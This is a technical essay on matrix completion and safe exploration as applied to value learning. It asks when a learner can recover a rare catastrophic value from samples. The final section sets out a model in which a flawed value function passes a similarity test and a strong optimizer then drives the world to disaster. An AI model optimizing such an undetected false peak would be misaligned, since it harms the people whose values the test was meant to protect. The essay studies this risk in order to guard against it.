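Nobody can inspect the error table in advance, so Negahban and Wainwright limit it indirectly. They assume the true table's spikiness is at most some number $\alpha^*$, and their estimator considers only tables whose largest entry is at most $\alpha^*$ times the typical size. Therefore, no error can exceed $2\alpha^*$ times that size.

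If ordinary entries have size 1 and the developer of a value learner sets this cap at 5, the estimator can't return anything below −5, even if the sample contains the −100 entry many times.

A cap of 100 would leave room for the disaster, but it weakens the guarantee. For tables of rank $r$, the bound on the squared error, as a fraction of the table's sum of squares, grows in proportion to

$$(\alpha^*)^2\,\frac{r\, n\log n}{m}$$

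Raising the cap from 1 to 100 and the rank from 1 to 2 multiplies this by 20,000, so the learner would need a billion draws instead of 50,000 to get the same bound. That is about a thousand draws for every cell in the table.

Other methods avoid the nuclear norm and store the table as a product of two thin tables, one with a short list of numbers for each row and one with a short list for each column. Wang, Zhang and Gu (2016) give such an algorithm in *A Unified Computational and Statistical Framework for Nonconvex Low-Rank Matrix Estimation*. After every step, it scales down any list whose Euclidean length exceeds a limit $\gamma$, a step they call essential for matrix completion. No entry of the product can then exceed $\gamma^2$ in size. A limit of 1 is enough for our ordinary entries, but the −100 needs a limit of at least 10.

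### No learner can do better on an unseen cell

The first section used two tables that differ in one hidden cell to show that no method can guarantee the right value for an unseen cell. Negahban and Wainwright use such a pair to explain why their error bound does not shrink to zero even with perfect measurements. Their tables differ in one cell by the size of a typical entry, and the sample will probably miss that cell.

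The argument also applies to learners that make random choices, and it quantifies their error. Suppose the cell holds 1 in world A and −100 in world B, and every other cell is the same in both. The learner draws 50,000 cells at random and then estimates the value of the differing cell as $X$.

With probability 0.951, the draws miss the cell. The learner then has exactly the same data in both worlds, so its estimate has the same distribution in both. Whatever number it picks,

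$$|X - 1| + |X + 100| \ge 101$$

because the distances from any point to 1 and to −100 add up to at least the distance between them. The expected errors in the two worlds therefore add up to at least 0.951 × 101, or about 96. In at least one of the worlds, the expected error is 48 or more.

This proof doesn't use low rank, the nuclear norm or the size of the learner, so it also holds for a neural network with any amount of computing power. It does require two assumptions.

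One is that the sampling takes no account of what the cells contain, so a deliberate search for disasters could do better.

The proof also assumes that both worlds are possible as far as the learner knows. If the learner knew that the table had rank 1, the visible cells would force the hidden one to be 1, and world B could not occur. The proof applies to a cell whose value neither the data nor any other knowledge constrains.

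Guessing −49.5, halfway between the two values, would halve the learner's worst possible error for this cell. But about 951,000 cells are unseen, and any of them might be the bad one. If the learner made a similar guess for all of them, its root-mean-square error would be close to 50 in a table whose ordinary entries are 1 and −1.

The agent can avoid the disastrous action without knowing which cell is bad if it chooses only among actions that the learner has seen in the current state. Each state has roughly 50 of these. If about half of the ordinary entries are 1, about 25 of the seen actions are worth 1, so the agent would still get the best available reward in practically every state. This restriction sacrifices little reward because every state has many equally good actions. It would sacrifice far more if the best action in a state were usually one that the learner had never seen.

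### What happens to a spike that the learner sees

The sample includes the −100 in only 5 percent of cases. A method that must match every known cell exactly will then preserve that value, but its estimates for the rest of the row will become unreliable.

The other 999 rows are all copies of one basic row, some with their signs reversed. If the row with the −100 doesn't fit this pattern, the table has rank 2 whatever numbers go into that row's unseen cells, so the lowest-rank rule can't determine the values of those roughly 950 cells. The column with the −100 has the same problem.

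Candès and Plan (2009) point out in *Matrix Completion with Noise* that if a row is unrelated to the others, one basically has to see every entry in it. So after one disaster in a state, a value learner has less reason to trust its estimates for the untried actions there.

Real ratings contain mistakes, so practical methods usually don't insist on an exact match. A common approach is to minimize

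$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{\text{known cells}} (X_{ij} - M_{ij})^2 + \tau\,\|X\|_*$$

where the penalty $\tau$ controls how strongly the method prefers a simple table. This kind of penalty is called regularization. If the learner has seen every cell once, the solution has a simple form: reduce each singular value $\sigma$ by $\tau$, and replace it with zero if the result is negative. Panish and Villani describe this operation, singular value thresholding, as one step of a completion algorithm.

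The table with the −100 has two nonzero singular values. One, about 999.9, comes from the ordinary pattern, and the other, about 100.9, comes almost entirely from the bad cell. Subtracting the same amount from both hardly changes the first but can reduce the second to zero.

| Penalty $\tau$ | An ordinary entry of 1 becomes | The entry of −100 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | −100 |
| 20 | 0.98 | −80 |
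| 50 | 0.95 | −50 |
| 101 | 0.90 | 0.7 |

With a penalty of 101, ordinary entries shrink by a tenth and the catastrophic action becomes mildly attractive, even though the learner has seen every cell in the table.

The danger is smaller when the learner has seen only 5 percent of the cells. The penalty never moves a known cell's estimate more than $\tau$ from its recorded value. The ordinary pattern has only a twentieth of the evidence it would have if every cell were known, so a penalty of around 50 would erase it. Any penalty small enough to preserve the pattern would therefore leave at least half of the −100.

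Smaller spikes are easier to remove. If the bad cell held −10, a penalty of 11 could remove it completely while reducing ordinary entries by about a fifth. A developer tuning the penalty for the best average accuracy might well accept that, particularly if the ratings were noisy.

Some methods keep suspected outliers in a separate table instead of shrinking them, and the next section describes these.

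### Average error and the error in each cell

As the previous section showed, a model can explain almost all the variance in a table and still miss a disaster. The root-mean-square error has the same weakness. If the learner completes our table perfectly except for the bad cell, where it puts 1, the error in that cell is 101, but the root-mean-square error over the whole table is only

$$\sqrt{\frac{101^2}{1{,}000{,}000}} \approx 0.1$$

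Most matrix completion theorems bound this kind of average. If the average error in an $n \times n$ table is $\epsilon$, a single entry can still be off by as much as $n\epsilon$. Here $n\epsilon$ is about 100, the size of the disaster.

*Match Made with Matrix Completion* (Tang, Chen and Xu, 2026) studies platforms that match workers with jobs and learn from past matches how well each type of worker suits each type of job. For some decisions the platform has to rank the jobs correctly for each worker, so estimates that are accurate only on average are not enough. A bound on the average error doesn't automatically give a useful bound on the error in each entry, so the paper adds a second stage of estimation to obtain one. The proof assumes that no reward is larger than a fixed limit and that the spikiness ratio stays below a constant. The paper defends the second assumption with the example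 of a table that has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, where nobody can recover the 1 without observing it.

Reinforcement learning has the same need, because an agent acts on the highest estimate in a row. If every estimate in the row is within $\epsilon$ of the truth, the chosen action has a true Q-value at most $2\epsilon$ below the best available. A small average error does not guarantee this, because the one wrong cell may have the highest estimate, as in the fire table.

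Shah, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Low-Rank Matrix Estimation*, developed a method that bounds the error in every cell. It assumes a simulator in which the learner can try any action in any state, along with limited rewards and Q-values that change smoothly. Each round has four steps:

1. Choose a grid of states and actions, finer than in the previous round.
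2. Try a selected part of the grid in the simulator, and estimate Q-values there from the rewards and the previous round's estimates.
3. Fill in the rest of the grid by assuming low rank.
4. Give every state-action pair off the grid the value of its nearest neighbour on it.

If two numbers describe a state, two more describe an action, and the target accuracy is 0.1, matrix completion reduces the number of samples from roughly a million to roughly 10,000, ignoring constants. The proof works only for small discount rates, meaning that the agent cares mainly about the near future. The smoothness assumption by itself also limits spikes, as a later section on continuous functions explains.

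Step 3 depends on a few "anchor" states and actions. *Model-free Low-Rank Reinforcement Learning via Leveraged Entry-wise Matrix Estimation* (Stojanovic, Jedra and Proutiere, 2024) points out that the method assumes that the block of cells where the anchor rows and columns cross has the same rank as the whole table. Our table has rank 2, but any block without the −100 has rank 1. The theorem therefore applies only if the block includes the bad cell, which the learner then measures directly.

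If a learner picks its anchors at random instead, the number of states it needs grows with the rank times the coherence. For our table, that product is 2 × 500 = 1,000, the total number of states.

Stojanovic and colleagues wanted to avoid both problems. Their algorithm, LoRa-PI (Low-Rank Policy Iteration), alternates between estimating the Q-values of its current policy and improving the policy. It spends half of each sampling budget on random cells to find out which rows and columns matter most, and the other half mainly on those. For $S$ states and $A$ actions, the number of samples that guarantees an error below $\epsilon$ in every cell of one policy's table is, up to constants and logarithms,

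$$\kappa^4\,\alpha^2\,\frac{(S+A)+\alpha^2}{(1-\gamma)^3\,\epsilon^2}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the spikiness ratio, and $\kappa$ is the largest singular value divided by the smallest non-zero one. The formula no longer includes coherence. This is a real advance, because a table with a small irregularity in one row no longer causes trouble through its coherence, but the formula still depends on spikiness.

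Suppose our table holds the Q-values of some policy. The denominator is the same in each case, so we need to compare only the numerators. Adding the −100 raises $\alpha$ from 1 to 99.5 and $\kappa$ from 1 to 9.9, which increases the numerator from about 2,000 to about 1.1 trillion. For a learner that assumes no structure and estimates every cell separately, the corresponding figure is $S \times A$, or one million.

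Stojanovic and colleagues say it is unclear whether the dependence on $\kappa$ is avoidable. Even without that factor, the formula would give about 118 million samples for the spiky table. The formula gives a sufficient number of samples, and the algorithm might need fewer. But assuming low rank saves samples by leaving most cells unmeasured, and once the table may contain a single −100, the guarantee requires more samples than measuring every cell would.

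## When a spike can be recovered after all

Most guarantees for completing a table assume that the learner samples every cell with equal probability. A learner that can sample some rows and columns more heavily, or that knows something about them in advance, can sometimes recover a table that contains a disaster.

### Sampling by leverage score

A row's leverage score is its share of the table's structure, the quantity $\|P_U e_i\|^2$ from the previous section. Column scores are defined the same way. In the 1,000-by-1,000 table of 1s and −1s with a single −100, the row and column containing the −100 each have a score of 1, and every other row and column has a score of 1/999.

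Chen, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2013), in *Completing Any Low-rank Matrix, Provably*, removed the incoherence condition by letting the sampling depend on these scores. Suppose the learner observes each cell of an $n \times n$ table independently, with probability at least

$$p_{ij} = \min\{1,\; c_0\,(\ell_i + \ell'_j)\,\log^2(2n)\}$$

where $\ell_i$ is the score of row $i$, $\ell'_j$ is the score of column $j$ and $c_0$ is an unspecified constant. Minimizing the nuclear norm then almost certainly recovers every cell exactly, however spiky the table is.

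With $c_0 = 1$, the learner observes about 12 percent of the ordinary cells in our table and every cell in the bad row and the bad column. That comes to about 117,000 observations. The −100 adds fewer than 2,000 to the total this formula gives. The formula for uniform sampling gave at least 48 million.

However, the learner observes the −100 cell with probability 1 rather than predicting it from the other cells. Setting the observation probabilities also requires knowing the leverage scores, which already single out the dangerous state and action.

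Chen and colleagues also show that sampling of this kind is nearly necessary. They consider rules that treat identical rows alike and identical columns alike, including uniform sampling and sampling in proportion to the size of the entries. For certain patterns of leverage scores, they construct a table on which any such rule can fail. If even one cell's chance of being sampled is too low for its leverage scores, then with probability at least 1/4, infinitely many other tables with the same rank and the same limits on leverage scores match every sampled cell. They acknowledge that the result covers only some sampling rules and some patterns of scores, so it does not prove that every other way of sampling fails on every table.

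A more intuitive rule, sampling cells in proportion to their size, can go wrong. If the learner drew 50,000 cells from our table this way, it would find the −100 about 99 percent of the time, but the roughly 950 unseen cells in that row would still be undetermined.

### Finding the scores by sampling

A learner that doesn't know the leverage scores can sometimes estimate them. Chen and colleagues give a procedure for tables whose structure is spread evenly over the rows but may be concentrated in a few columns:

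1. Choose a few rows at random and observe every cell in them.
2. Compute the columns' leverage scores from those rows.
3. Sample the rest of the table according to the scores, and complete it.

This works well for an action that is disastrous in many states. Suppose pouring petrol on a fire has a value of −100 in all 1,000 states, and the other actions follow the usual pattern. With the constant set to 1, the procedure observes about 14 states fully. Any one of them shows that petrol is dangerous, and the learner then observes the whole petrol column.

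If petrol were disastrous in only a fraction $f$ of the states, the learner would have to fully observe roughly $(1 + 1/f)\log n$ states. This is about 30 states if $f$ is 30 percent and about 700 if $f$ is 1 percent. If petrol were disastrous in a single state, the learner would have to observe the entire table. If it stopped at 14 states, it would have a 1.4 percent chance of including the bad one.

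The same procedure with rows and columns swapped can find a bad state, such as a room full of gas where switching on almost anything could cause an explosion. The learner tries a few actions in every state. This is often harder, because a developer can usually list an agent's actions but not all the states it might reach.

Nobody would pour petrol on 1,000 fires to measure a column of values, so in practice the values would have to come from simulations or invented cases.

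Chen and colleagues propose a two-phase method for tables where both rows and columns may be uneven, but they do not prove that it works. The learner draws some of its samples uniformly at random, estimates all the leverage scores from them, and draws the rest according to the estimates. They tested the method on 500-by-500 tables of rank 5, drawing two thirds of the samples in the uniform phase. Unless the structure was highly concentrated, the method needed about 31,000 samples, an eighth of the table, which was almost as few as when the learner used the true scores.

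On our table, a budget of 50,000 allows about 33,000 uniform samples, which miss the −100 about 97 percent of the time. When they miss it, the estimated scores don't indicate which row or column contains it, so the remaining samples are no more likely to find it than random ones. The overall chance of finding the −100 is about 5 percent, the same as for uniform sampling.

Chen and colleagues say that the method performs worse when almost all of a table's energy (the sum of its squared entries) is in a few cells. Kundu (2015), in *Relaxed Leverage Sampling for Low-rank Matrix Completion*, makes the same criticism of the method when it is applied to tables with only a few non-zero entries. Kundu's sampling rule subtracts the product of the two leverage scores from their sum, which reduces the number of observations needed but still requires knowing or estimating the scores.

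The method is more useful if the uniform phase happens to sample the −100. If the learner allows for a rank of 2, the row and column containing it then get estimated scores close to 1, and the remaining budget covers nearly all of their cells. The learner therefore checks the other actions in that state and the same action in other states.

LoRa-PI, the two-phase algorithm that Stojanovic and colleagues developed for Q-values, uses the estimated scores to choose anchor states and actions, measures their rows and columns, and calculates the remaining cells from them. In a table of rank 1 with one anchor state $s_0$ and one anchor action $a_0$, the calculation amounts to

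$$\hat Q(s,a) = \frac{Q(s,a_0)\,Q(s_0,a)}{Q(s_0,a_0)}$$

In the fire table, if the tea towel is the anchor state and covering the fire is the anchor action, this gives pouring water on burning oil a value of 12 × 4 / 3 = 16. The learner gets −100 only if burning oil or pouring water is an anchor, because the learner then measures that cell directly.

### Separating exceptions from the pattern

Another approach treats a table as the sum of a low-rank pattern $L$ and a table $S$ of exceptions, which is sparse, meaning that most of its entries are zero. Candès, Li and colleagues (2009), in *Robust Principal Component Analysis?*, separate the two by solving

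$$\text{minimize } \|L\|_* + \lambda \sum_{i,j}|S_{ij}| \quad \text{subject to } L + S = M$$

with $\lambda = 1/\sqrt{n}$ for an $n \times n$ table. In surveillance video, for example, $L$ captures the stationary background and $S$ the people moving in front of it.

Suppose the learner has our full table. Keeping the −100 in $L$ would raise the nuclear norm by about 101. Storing the difference of −101 in $S$ instead adds only $101/\sqrt{1{,}000}$, or about 3.2, to the objective. The method therefore puts the ordinary pattern in $L$ and the exception in $S$, and their sum at that entry is exactly −100. With the heaviest penalty in the previous section, the estimate for the same entry was 0.7.

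Candès and colleagues prove that the separation is exact, with high probability, if the pattern is incoherent and of sufficiently low rank, and if the exceptions lie in random positions and do not fill too much of the table. The exceptions can be of any size, so a disaster of −1,000,000 would be no harder to separate than one of −100.

The conditions exclude tables in which a pattern and an exception look alike. A table with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere is both low-rank and sparse, so the 1 could belong to either part. A bad column causes a similar problem. If petrol has a value of −100 in every state, and 1s and −1s are equally common in the basic column, the total that the method minimizes is about 4,162 whether it puts the petrol column in $L$ or in $S$.

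The agent also has to use the sum of the two parts. Candès and colleagues use their method to remove shadows and reflections, which $S$ contains, from photographs of faces. A developer who similarly discarded $S$ as recording errors would leave the agent with a value of 1 for the catastrophic action.

The method can't recover an exception in a cell that the learner has not seen. Candès and colleagues extend their theorem to a learner that sees a random 10 percent of the cells, some of them corrupted, but the extension guarantees only that the learner will recover $L$. The data don't constrain $S$ in an unseen cell, and any non-zero entry there would increase the quantity that the method minimizes. The method therefore sets that entry of $S$ to zero and fills the cell from the pattern, so the unseen −100 in our table becomes a 1.

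If the sample includes the −100, the method has an advantage over ordinary completion. Once the exception is in $S$, the rest of the row fits the basic pattern again, and the learner can fill in the untried actions in that state. This is reasonable if the disaster is isolated. If the disaster is a sign that the whole state is dangerous, the learner will be too confident about the other actions, and it would be safer to check them, as the two-phase method does.

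### Using known features of states and actions

A learner may also know something about the rows and columns before it sees any values. Xu, Jin and Zhou, in *Speedup Matrix Completion with Side Information*, represent this knowledge as a matrix $A$ of row features and a matrix $B$ of column features, and assume that

$$M = A\,Z\,B^{\top}$$

The learner then only has to find the smaller matrix $Z$, which has one entry for each pair of a row feature and a column feature. With $r_a$ row features and $r_b$ column features, the learner needs a number of samples that grows with $r(r_a + r_b)$, up to logarithmic factors, instead of with the number of rows and columns.

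Suppose that 20 of our 1,000 states involve burning liquids, that 30 of the 1,000 actions add water, and that each of the 600 combinations is 100 worse than the usual pattern predicts. A random sample of 5 percent of the cells includes about 30 of these combinations, but none for about one in five of the burning liquids. A learner without features has no evidence that water is dangerous on those liquids. If the learner knows which states involve burning liquids and which actions add water, it can estimate a single entry of $Z$ from the 30 examples and apply it to the other 570 cells.

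The method even works for a new liquid with no observed values. *Fast and Sample Efficient Inductive Matrix Completion via Multi-Phase Procrustes Flow*, a 2018 paper, explains that researchers call this kind of completion "inductive" because it extends to data points the learner has not observed.

The features have to be shared, though. Xu and colleagues represent a lack of side information by giving every row its own private feature. A feature that only the burning pan has would likewise not help the learner generalize from other fires. Xu and colleagues still require both the table and the features to be incoherent.

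Yang and Ma (2026), in *Sample-efficient inductive matrix completion with noise and inexact side-information*, use an effective size to measure how much the features help. It replaces the table's real size in the sampling formula, and ranges from the number of features, when each is spread over many rows, to the full size of the table, when they don't help. In simulations on rank-10 tables of 1,000 by 1,000 cells, with 50 exact features on each side, their method recovered the tables from about 0.14 percent of the cells.

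Real features are rarely exact. Yang and Ma prove that when the features miss part of the table's structure, their method still works with the smaller sample, but its error includes a term proportional to the mismatch. They argue that no method can remove this term without more samples. They also assume that the mismatch is spread over many rows and columns, which again excludes a single disaster that the features don't describe. To reduce the error, they propose penalizing departures from the features instead of forbidding them. Observed values can then correct the features, but not for a cell that nobody has observed.

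### Unseen combinations of seen factors

Sometimes the learner has seen every state and every action, but not every combination. *Tackling Combinatorial Distribution Shift* (Simchowitz, Gupta and Zhang) studies this case by dividing a table of states and actions into four blocks. The training data cover three of them, and the learner has to predict the fourth, which combines the remaining rows with the remaining columns. A robot, for example, might have to handle an object with a new combination of mass, shape and size.

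They assume that the expected value of a combination is an inner product, $\langle f(x), g(y)\rangle$, where $f(x)$ is a list of numbers for the row and $g(y)$ is a list for the column. The learner has to infer both lists. The table's singular values may decline gradually, so it need not have exactly low rank. But every feature that matters in the unseen block must also appear in the block where the familiar rows and columns meet.

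Water on burning oil breaks this last condition. In the fire table, we can give burning oil the list (4, 1) and pouring water the list (4, −116), so that their inner product is 16 − 116 = −100. The second number is zero for every other fire and action, so it doesn't affect any visible cell and the learner can't infer it. Simchowitz and colleagues give a similar example of a table with no unique completion because the unseen block contains structure missing from the familiar one.

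The learner could predict that a bucket of water is dangerous on burning oil if it had seen a hose make burning oil worse, and had seen both the hose and the bucket make burning petrol worse. From those examples it could infer the second number for oil and for the bucket. This is more evidence than the method with known features needs, because that method can recognize oil as a burning liquid without having seen it react badly to anything.

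Even when all the assumptions hold, the guarantee covers only the average squared error over the test combinations, not the error in each one.

### Which hazards a learner can recover

The table applies these results to four shapes of hazard, assuming that the rest of the value table follows a simple pattern.

| Hazard | Example | Can the learner recover it? | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad action | Pouring petrol on a fire | Yes, if the action is disastrous in many states | Observations of every action in a few random states |
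| Bad state | A room full of gas | Yes, if the learner samples that state | Observations of a few actions in every state |
| Bad pair | Water on burning oil, with no similar examples | Only by observing that pair | A search that reaches the cell, and a method that preserves exceptions |
| Bad pair with informative features | Water on burning oil, when the learner knows which fires involve liquids and which actions add water | Yes, without observing that pair | Examples of the same features causing harm elsewhere |

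## Smooth functions, thin spikes and strong optimization

So far, each hazard has occupied a cell, a row or a column of a table. But many situations and actions vary continuously, such as the temperature of the oil or the amount of water a robot pours. Learners that work in continuous spaces usually assume that values are smooth. If they are, a disaster can't sit at a single point among good actions, because the actions next to it must be nearly as bad. But it can still occupy a region so small that random tests never reach it.

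### From average agreement to worst-case agreement

Suppose $n$ numbers between 0 and 1 describe each state-action pair. Let $f$ be the pair's true value and $g$ the value a learner assigns to it, both between 0 and 1. The distance between two pairs is the largest difference in any of their $n$ numbers. A function has a slope of at most $L$ if its values at any two points differ by no more than $L$ times the distance between the points. Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition.

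Suppose also that $g$ is within a tolerance $\alpha$ of $f$ everywhere except in a region that fills a fraction $\beta$ of the space. To find out how wrong $g$ can be in that region, take any point $x$ there and draw a cube with sides of length $w$ that contains it. If the cube's volume, $w^n$, is greater than $\beta$, the cube can't fit inside the region. It must therefore contain a point $x'$ where $f$ and $g$ agree within $\alpha$, and $x'$ is at most $w$ away from $x$. If both functions have slopes of at most $L$, then

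$$|f(x)-g(x)| \le |f(x)-f(x')| + |f(x')-g(x')| + |g(x')-g(x)| \le \alpha + 2Lw$$

Choosing the smallest possible cube gives a maximum error of $\alpha + 2L\beta^{1/n}$. The table shows this bound when $\beta$ is one in a million, $\alpha$ is 0.05 and $L$ is 1.

| Dimensions $n$ | Width of the region, $\beta^{1/n}$ | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.001 | 0.052 |
| 6 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 1.05 |
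| 100 | 0.87 | 1.79 |

No two values can differ by more than 1, so the bound is useless in about 20 or more dimensions. A larger $L$ makes the bound looser, and $L$ can't be smaller than 1 if the values cover the whole range from 0 to 1.

More testing doesn't solve this. A developer needs about three million random tests with no disagreements to be 95 percent confident that $\beta$ is below one in a million. Reducing the width to 0.05 in 100 dimensions would require a $\beta$ of about $10^{-130}$, which is far too small to confirm by random testing.

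The failure that the bound allows for can actually occur. Suppose the true value is 1 everywhere except around one point, where it falls to 0 with a slope of 10. This dip is 0.2 wide along every axis. In two dimensions it fills 4 percent of the space, and a few hundred random tests would almost certainly find it. In ten dimensions it fills about one ten-millionth, and in 100 dimensions about $10^{-70}$. A learner that assigned a value of 1 everywhere would then pass any feasible random test.

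The width depends on how many of the dimensions affect the values. If $f$ and $g$ depend only on the same two of the 100 numbers, the width is 0.001 again. This is a good reason to hope Zarncke is right that human values have few dimensions, although the learner would still have to find the right ones.

The calculation also assumes that the tests cover the space evenly. If the tests come from ordinary kitchens, burning pans could make up less than a millionth of them but cover a wide region of the space, and the argument about cubes would fail.

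### Certifying nearby actions as safe

A slope limit is more useful to an agent that explores step by step. If the agent knows that one action is safe by a wide margin, it can infer that similar actions are safe too. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) turned this idea into an algorithm called SafeOpt.

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. After some measurements, it gives an estimate and a margin of error for every untried action. The margin is usually wider for actions less similar to the measured ones. A setting called the length scale controls how far each measurement's influence reaches.

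SafeOpt starts with at least one action that is known to be safe and a threshold $h$ that no value may fall below. In each round it does the following:

1. It computes a lower limit $\ell(x)$ and an upper limit on the value of each action.
2. It certifies a new action $x'$ if some certified action $x$ satisfies $\ell(x) - L\,d(x,x') \ge h$, where $d(x,x')$ is the distance between them.
3. Among the certified actions, it picks out those that might be the best and those that might help to certify others, and tries the one with the widest margin of error.

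For example, if the threshold is 0, the slope limit is 2 and an action has a value of at least 6, then every action within a distance of 3 must also meet the threshold.

Sui and colleagues prove that, with high probability, SafeOpt never tries an unsafe action and eventually finds an action close to the best it can reach safely. That action may be far from the best overall, because the algorithm can't cross a wide stretch of unsafe actions to reach a better region.

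They tested SafeOpt on 943 people's ratings of 1,682 films, describing each film with 20 numbers from a low-rank factorization of the ratings table. A film counted as unsafe if its rating was below the average. For one person who loved *Return of the Jedi*, a standard method with no safety rule recommended an unsafe film, *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, on its fourth try. SafeOpt very rarely recommended an unsafe film to anyone.

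An agent that moves through the world also has to avoid places it can't leave. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) extended the method to state-action pairs. Its algorithm, SafeMDP, lets the agent visit a state only if the state is certified, the agent can reach it safely, and a certified path leads back.

In a simulation, a rover had to explore 120 by 70 metres of real Martian terrain, with a crater that it could enter but not leave. SafeMDP explored more than 80 percent of the safely reachable area and stayed out of the crater. A version that ignored return paths got stuck, and one that ignored the safety threshold eventually attempted an unsafe move at the crater's edge. The team had to tune the smoothness settings to get both safety and good exploration, so the experiment shows that the method can work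 with well-chosen settings. They also used narrower margins of error than their theorem requires, so the theorem doesn't cover the experiment.

### When the assumed smoothness is wrong

Suppose the four fires in the fire table lie on a line, one unit apart. Pouring water has a value of 4 on the tea towel, 8 on the paper and 12 on the log, so a slope of 4 fits all three measurements exactly. An agent that uses 4 as its slope limit and 0 as its threshold calculates a value of at least 12 − 4 = 8 for the burning oil and certifies water as safe, although the true value is −100.

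The real slope between the log and the oil is 112. An agent that used this limit would not make the mistake. But from its measurement on the log, it could certify fires only within a distance of 12/112, or about 0.11, so it would learn nothing about burning paper.

Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) measured this trade-off in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*. SafeOpt's margins of error depend on an upper bound on the RKHS norm, which is larger for functions that vary more sharply. The team generated 100 functions with a norm of 10 and ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on each, allowing a failure probability of 1 percent.

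| Assumed limit on the norm | Runs that never got started | Runs with an unsafe trial | Unsafe runs on the worst function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 (too smooth) | 3.2% | 0.9% | 13.4% |
| 10 (correct) | 30.4% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 (too rough) | 68.3% | 0% | 0% |

SafeOpt's guarantee is supposed to hold for every function, but on the worst one the failure rate was 13 times the permitted level, even though the average of 0.9 percent in the first row looks acceptable. A common shortcut is to ignore the norm and use margins of two standard deviations, as Turchetta and colleagues did with the rover. In these tests, the shortcut led to unsafe trials in 28.6 percent of runs on the worst function.

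Overestimating the length scale causes the same kind of failure. When Fiedler and colleagues set it four times too long, they found violations in 12.57 percent of all runs. They also report 9.43 percent for the worst function. These figures can't both be right, since the worst function's rate can't be lower than the overall rate, but both are far above 1 percent. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026), where the task is tuning an antenna's beam, also warns that a longer length scale widens the region the algorithm treats as safe and raises the risk of choosing unsafe points.

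Fiedler and colleagues propose an algorithm called LoSBO that takes the Gaussian process out of the safety rule. If the latest measurement is $y$ and measurements are never off by more than $E$, LoSBO certifies $x'$ when

$$y - E - L\,d(x,x') \ge h$$

The true value at $x$ is at least $y - E$, and it can fall by at most $L\,d(x,x')$ between $x$ and $x'$, so every certified action is safe. In the experiments, LoSBO had no unsafe trials and found better solutions than SafeOpt did when SafeOpt was given the correct norm.

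The experimenters could calculate $L$ because they had made the functions themselves. In practice someone has to supply it, and *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) states that estimating $L$ is about as difficult as estimating the norm. It and *PACSBO* (2024) both estimate the norm from data, so the user doesn't have to supply it. This helps if the function is about as rough in the untried region as in the tried one. But, as with any unseen cell, no estimate based only on the towel, the paper and the log can reveal the drop at the burning oil.

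### A false peak that passes the test

In all these examples, the true values contain a drop that the learner doesn't expect. The learner's function can also be irregular, with a high value where the true value is low. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies how badly such errors can misdirect a powerful agent. In the paper's model, researchers train an agent until its value function $g$ passes a test of similarity to the human value function $f$. The agent then optimizes the world for $g$.

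They define an optimizer as a rule that takes a value function, a starting distribution over states of the world and a power $k$, and returns a new distribution. With $k = 0$ nothing changes. As $k$ grows, the expected value of $g$ never falls, and in the limit it approaches the highest value available, with almost all the probability on states where $g$ is close to its maximum. One example is the Boltzmann optimizer:

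$$\Omega_k(g,p)(x) = \frac{p(x)\,e^{k g(x)}}{\sum_y p(y)\,e^{k g(y)}}$$

where $p$ is the starting distribution. A value function $g$ is catastrophic if every optimizer, from every starting distribution, eventually drives the expected human value down to its minimum.

Their first example is a railway junction with two trains and two switches. People value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where 0 is a crash. The agent agrees on the first three but gives the crash a value of 1. If all four settings start out equally likely, the expected human value is 0.5. A Boltzmann optimizer with $k = 10$ makes the crash 70 percent likely and lowers the expected value to 0.26. With $k = 50$, the crash is more than 99 percent likely.

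Theorem 4.1 generalizes this to any finite world where values lie between 0 and 1, people don't value all states equally, and no state is perfect. The test allows $f$ and $g$ to disagree on at most a fraction $\beta$ of states. A catastrophic $g$ can pass exactly when $\beta$ is at least 1 divided by the number of states, so a single disagreement is enough. The proof takes the state that people value least and raises its value in $g$ to 1, above every other state.

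Perfect states make this harder, because a false peak can then only tie with them. Theorem 4.2 covers worlds where $f$ takes at least three different values. A catastrophic $g$ can pass exactly when

$$\beta \ge \frac{\text{number of perfect states} + 1}{\text{number of states}}$$

since $g$ has to be wrong about every perfect state as well as the worst one. The 1,000-by-1,000 table from the earlier sections is a case of this if each cell is one possible outcome, and 1s and −1s are equally common. A learner that mistakes the −100 for a 1 creates a tie with about half a million good outcomes. To be catastrophic in this strict sense, it would have to be wrong about roughly half the table. A learner that isn't catastrophic in this sense can still be dangerous, because some optimizers might settle the tie in favour of the disaster.

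Theorem 5.1 moves to the continuous space of the first calculation. Both functions are continuous and cover the full range from 0 to 1, and the test requires that they differ by more than $\alpha$ with probability less than $\beta$. For every human value function, and however small $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are, some catastrophic $g$ passes. Cross and colleagues construct one in four steps:

1. Start with $f$ and trim its highest and lowest values by no more than $\alpha/2$, which keeps the result within the tolerance.
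2. At a state $b$ where $f$ is 0, add a narrow cone that rises to 1.
3. Somewhere else, add a narrow cone that falls to 0, so that $g$ still covers the full range.
4. Shrink the cones until the test samples them with probability less than $\beta$.

Now $g$ reaches 1 only at the peak at $b$, so a strong enough optimizer ends up there, where the human value is 0.

The theorem doesn't limit how steep the cones can be. In two dimensions, with $\alpha = 0.1$ and a uniform test with $\beta$ at one in a million, their radius must be less than 0.0004, so the peak can have a slope of about 2,400. A limit on slopes would exclude such a peak. If $f$ and $g$ both have slopes of at most 10, the earlier bound gives a maximum error of 0.12, so the state that $g$ ranks highest has a true value of at least 0.88.

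In 100 dimensions a slope limit offers much less protection, because a spike can fill very little of the volume and still be wide and fairly gentle. If $b$ is at the centre of the space, a cone with a radius of 0.4 fills less than $10^{-79}$ of the volume, and the straight-line slope from its edge to its peak needs to be only about 2.4.

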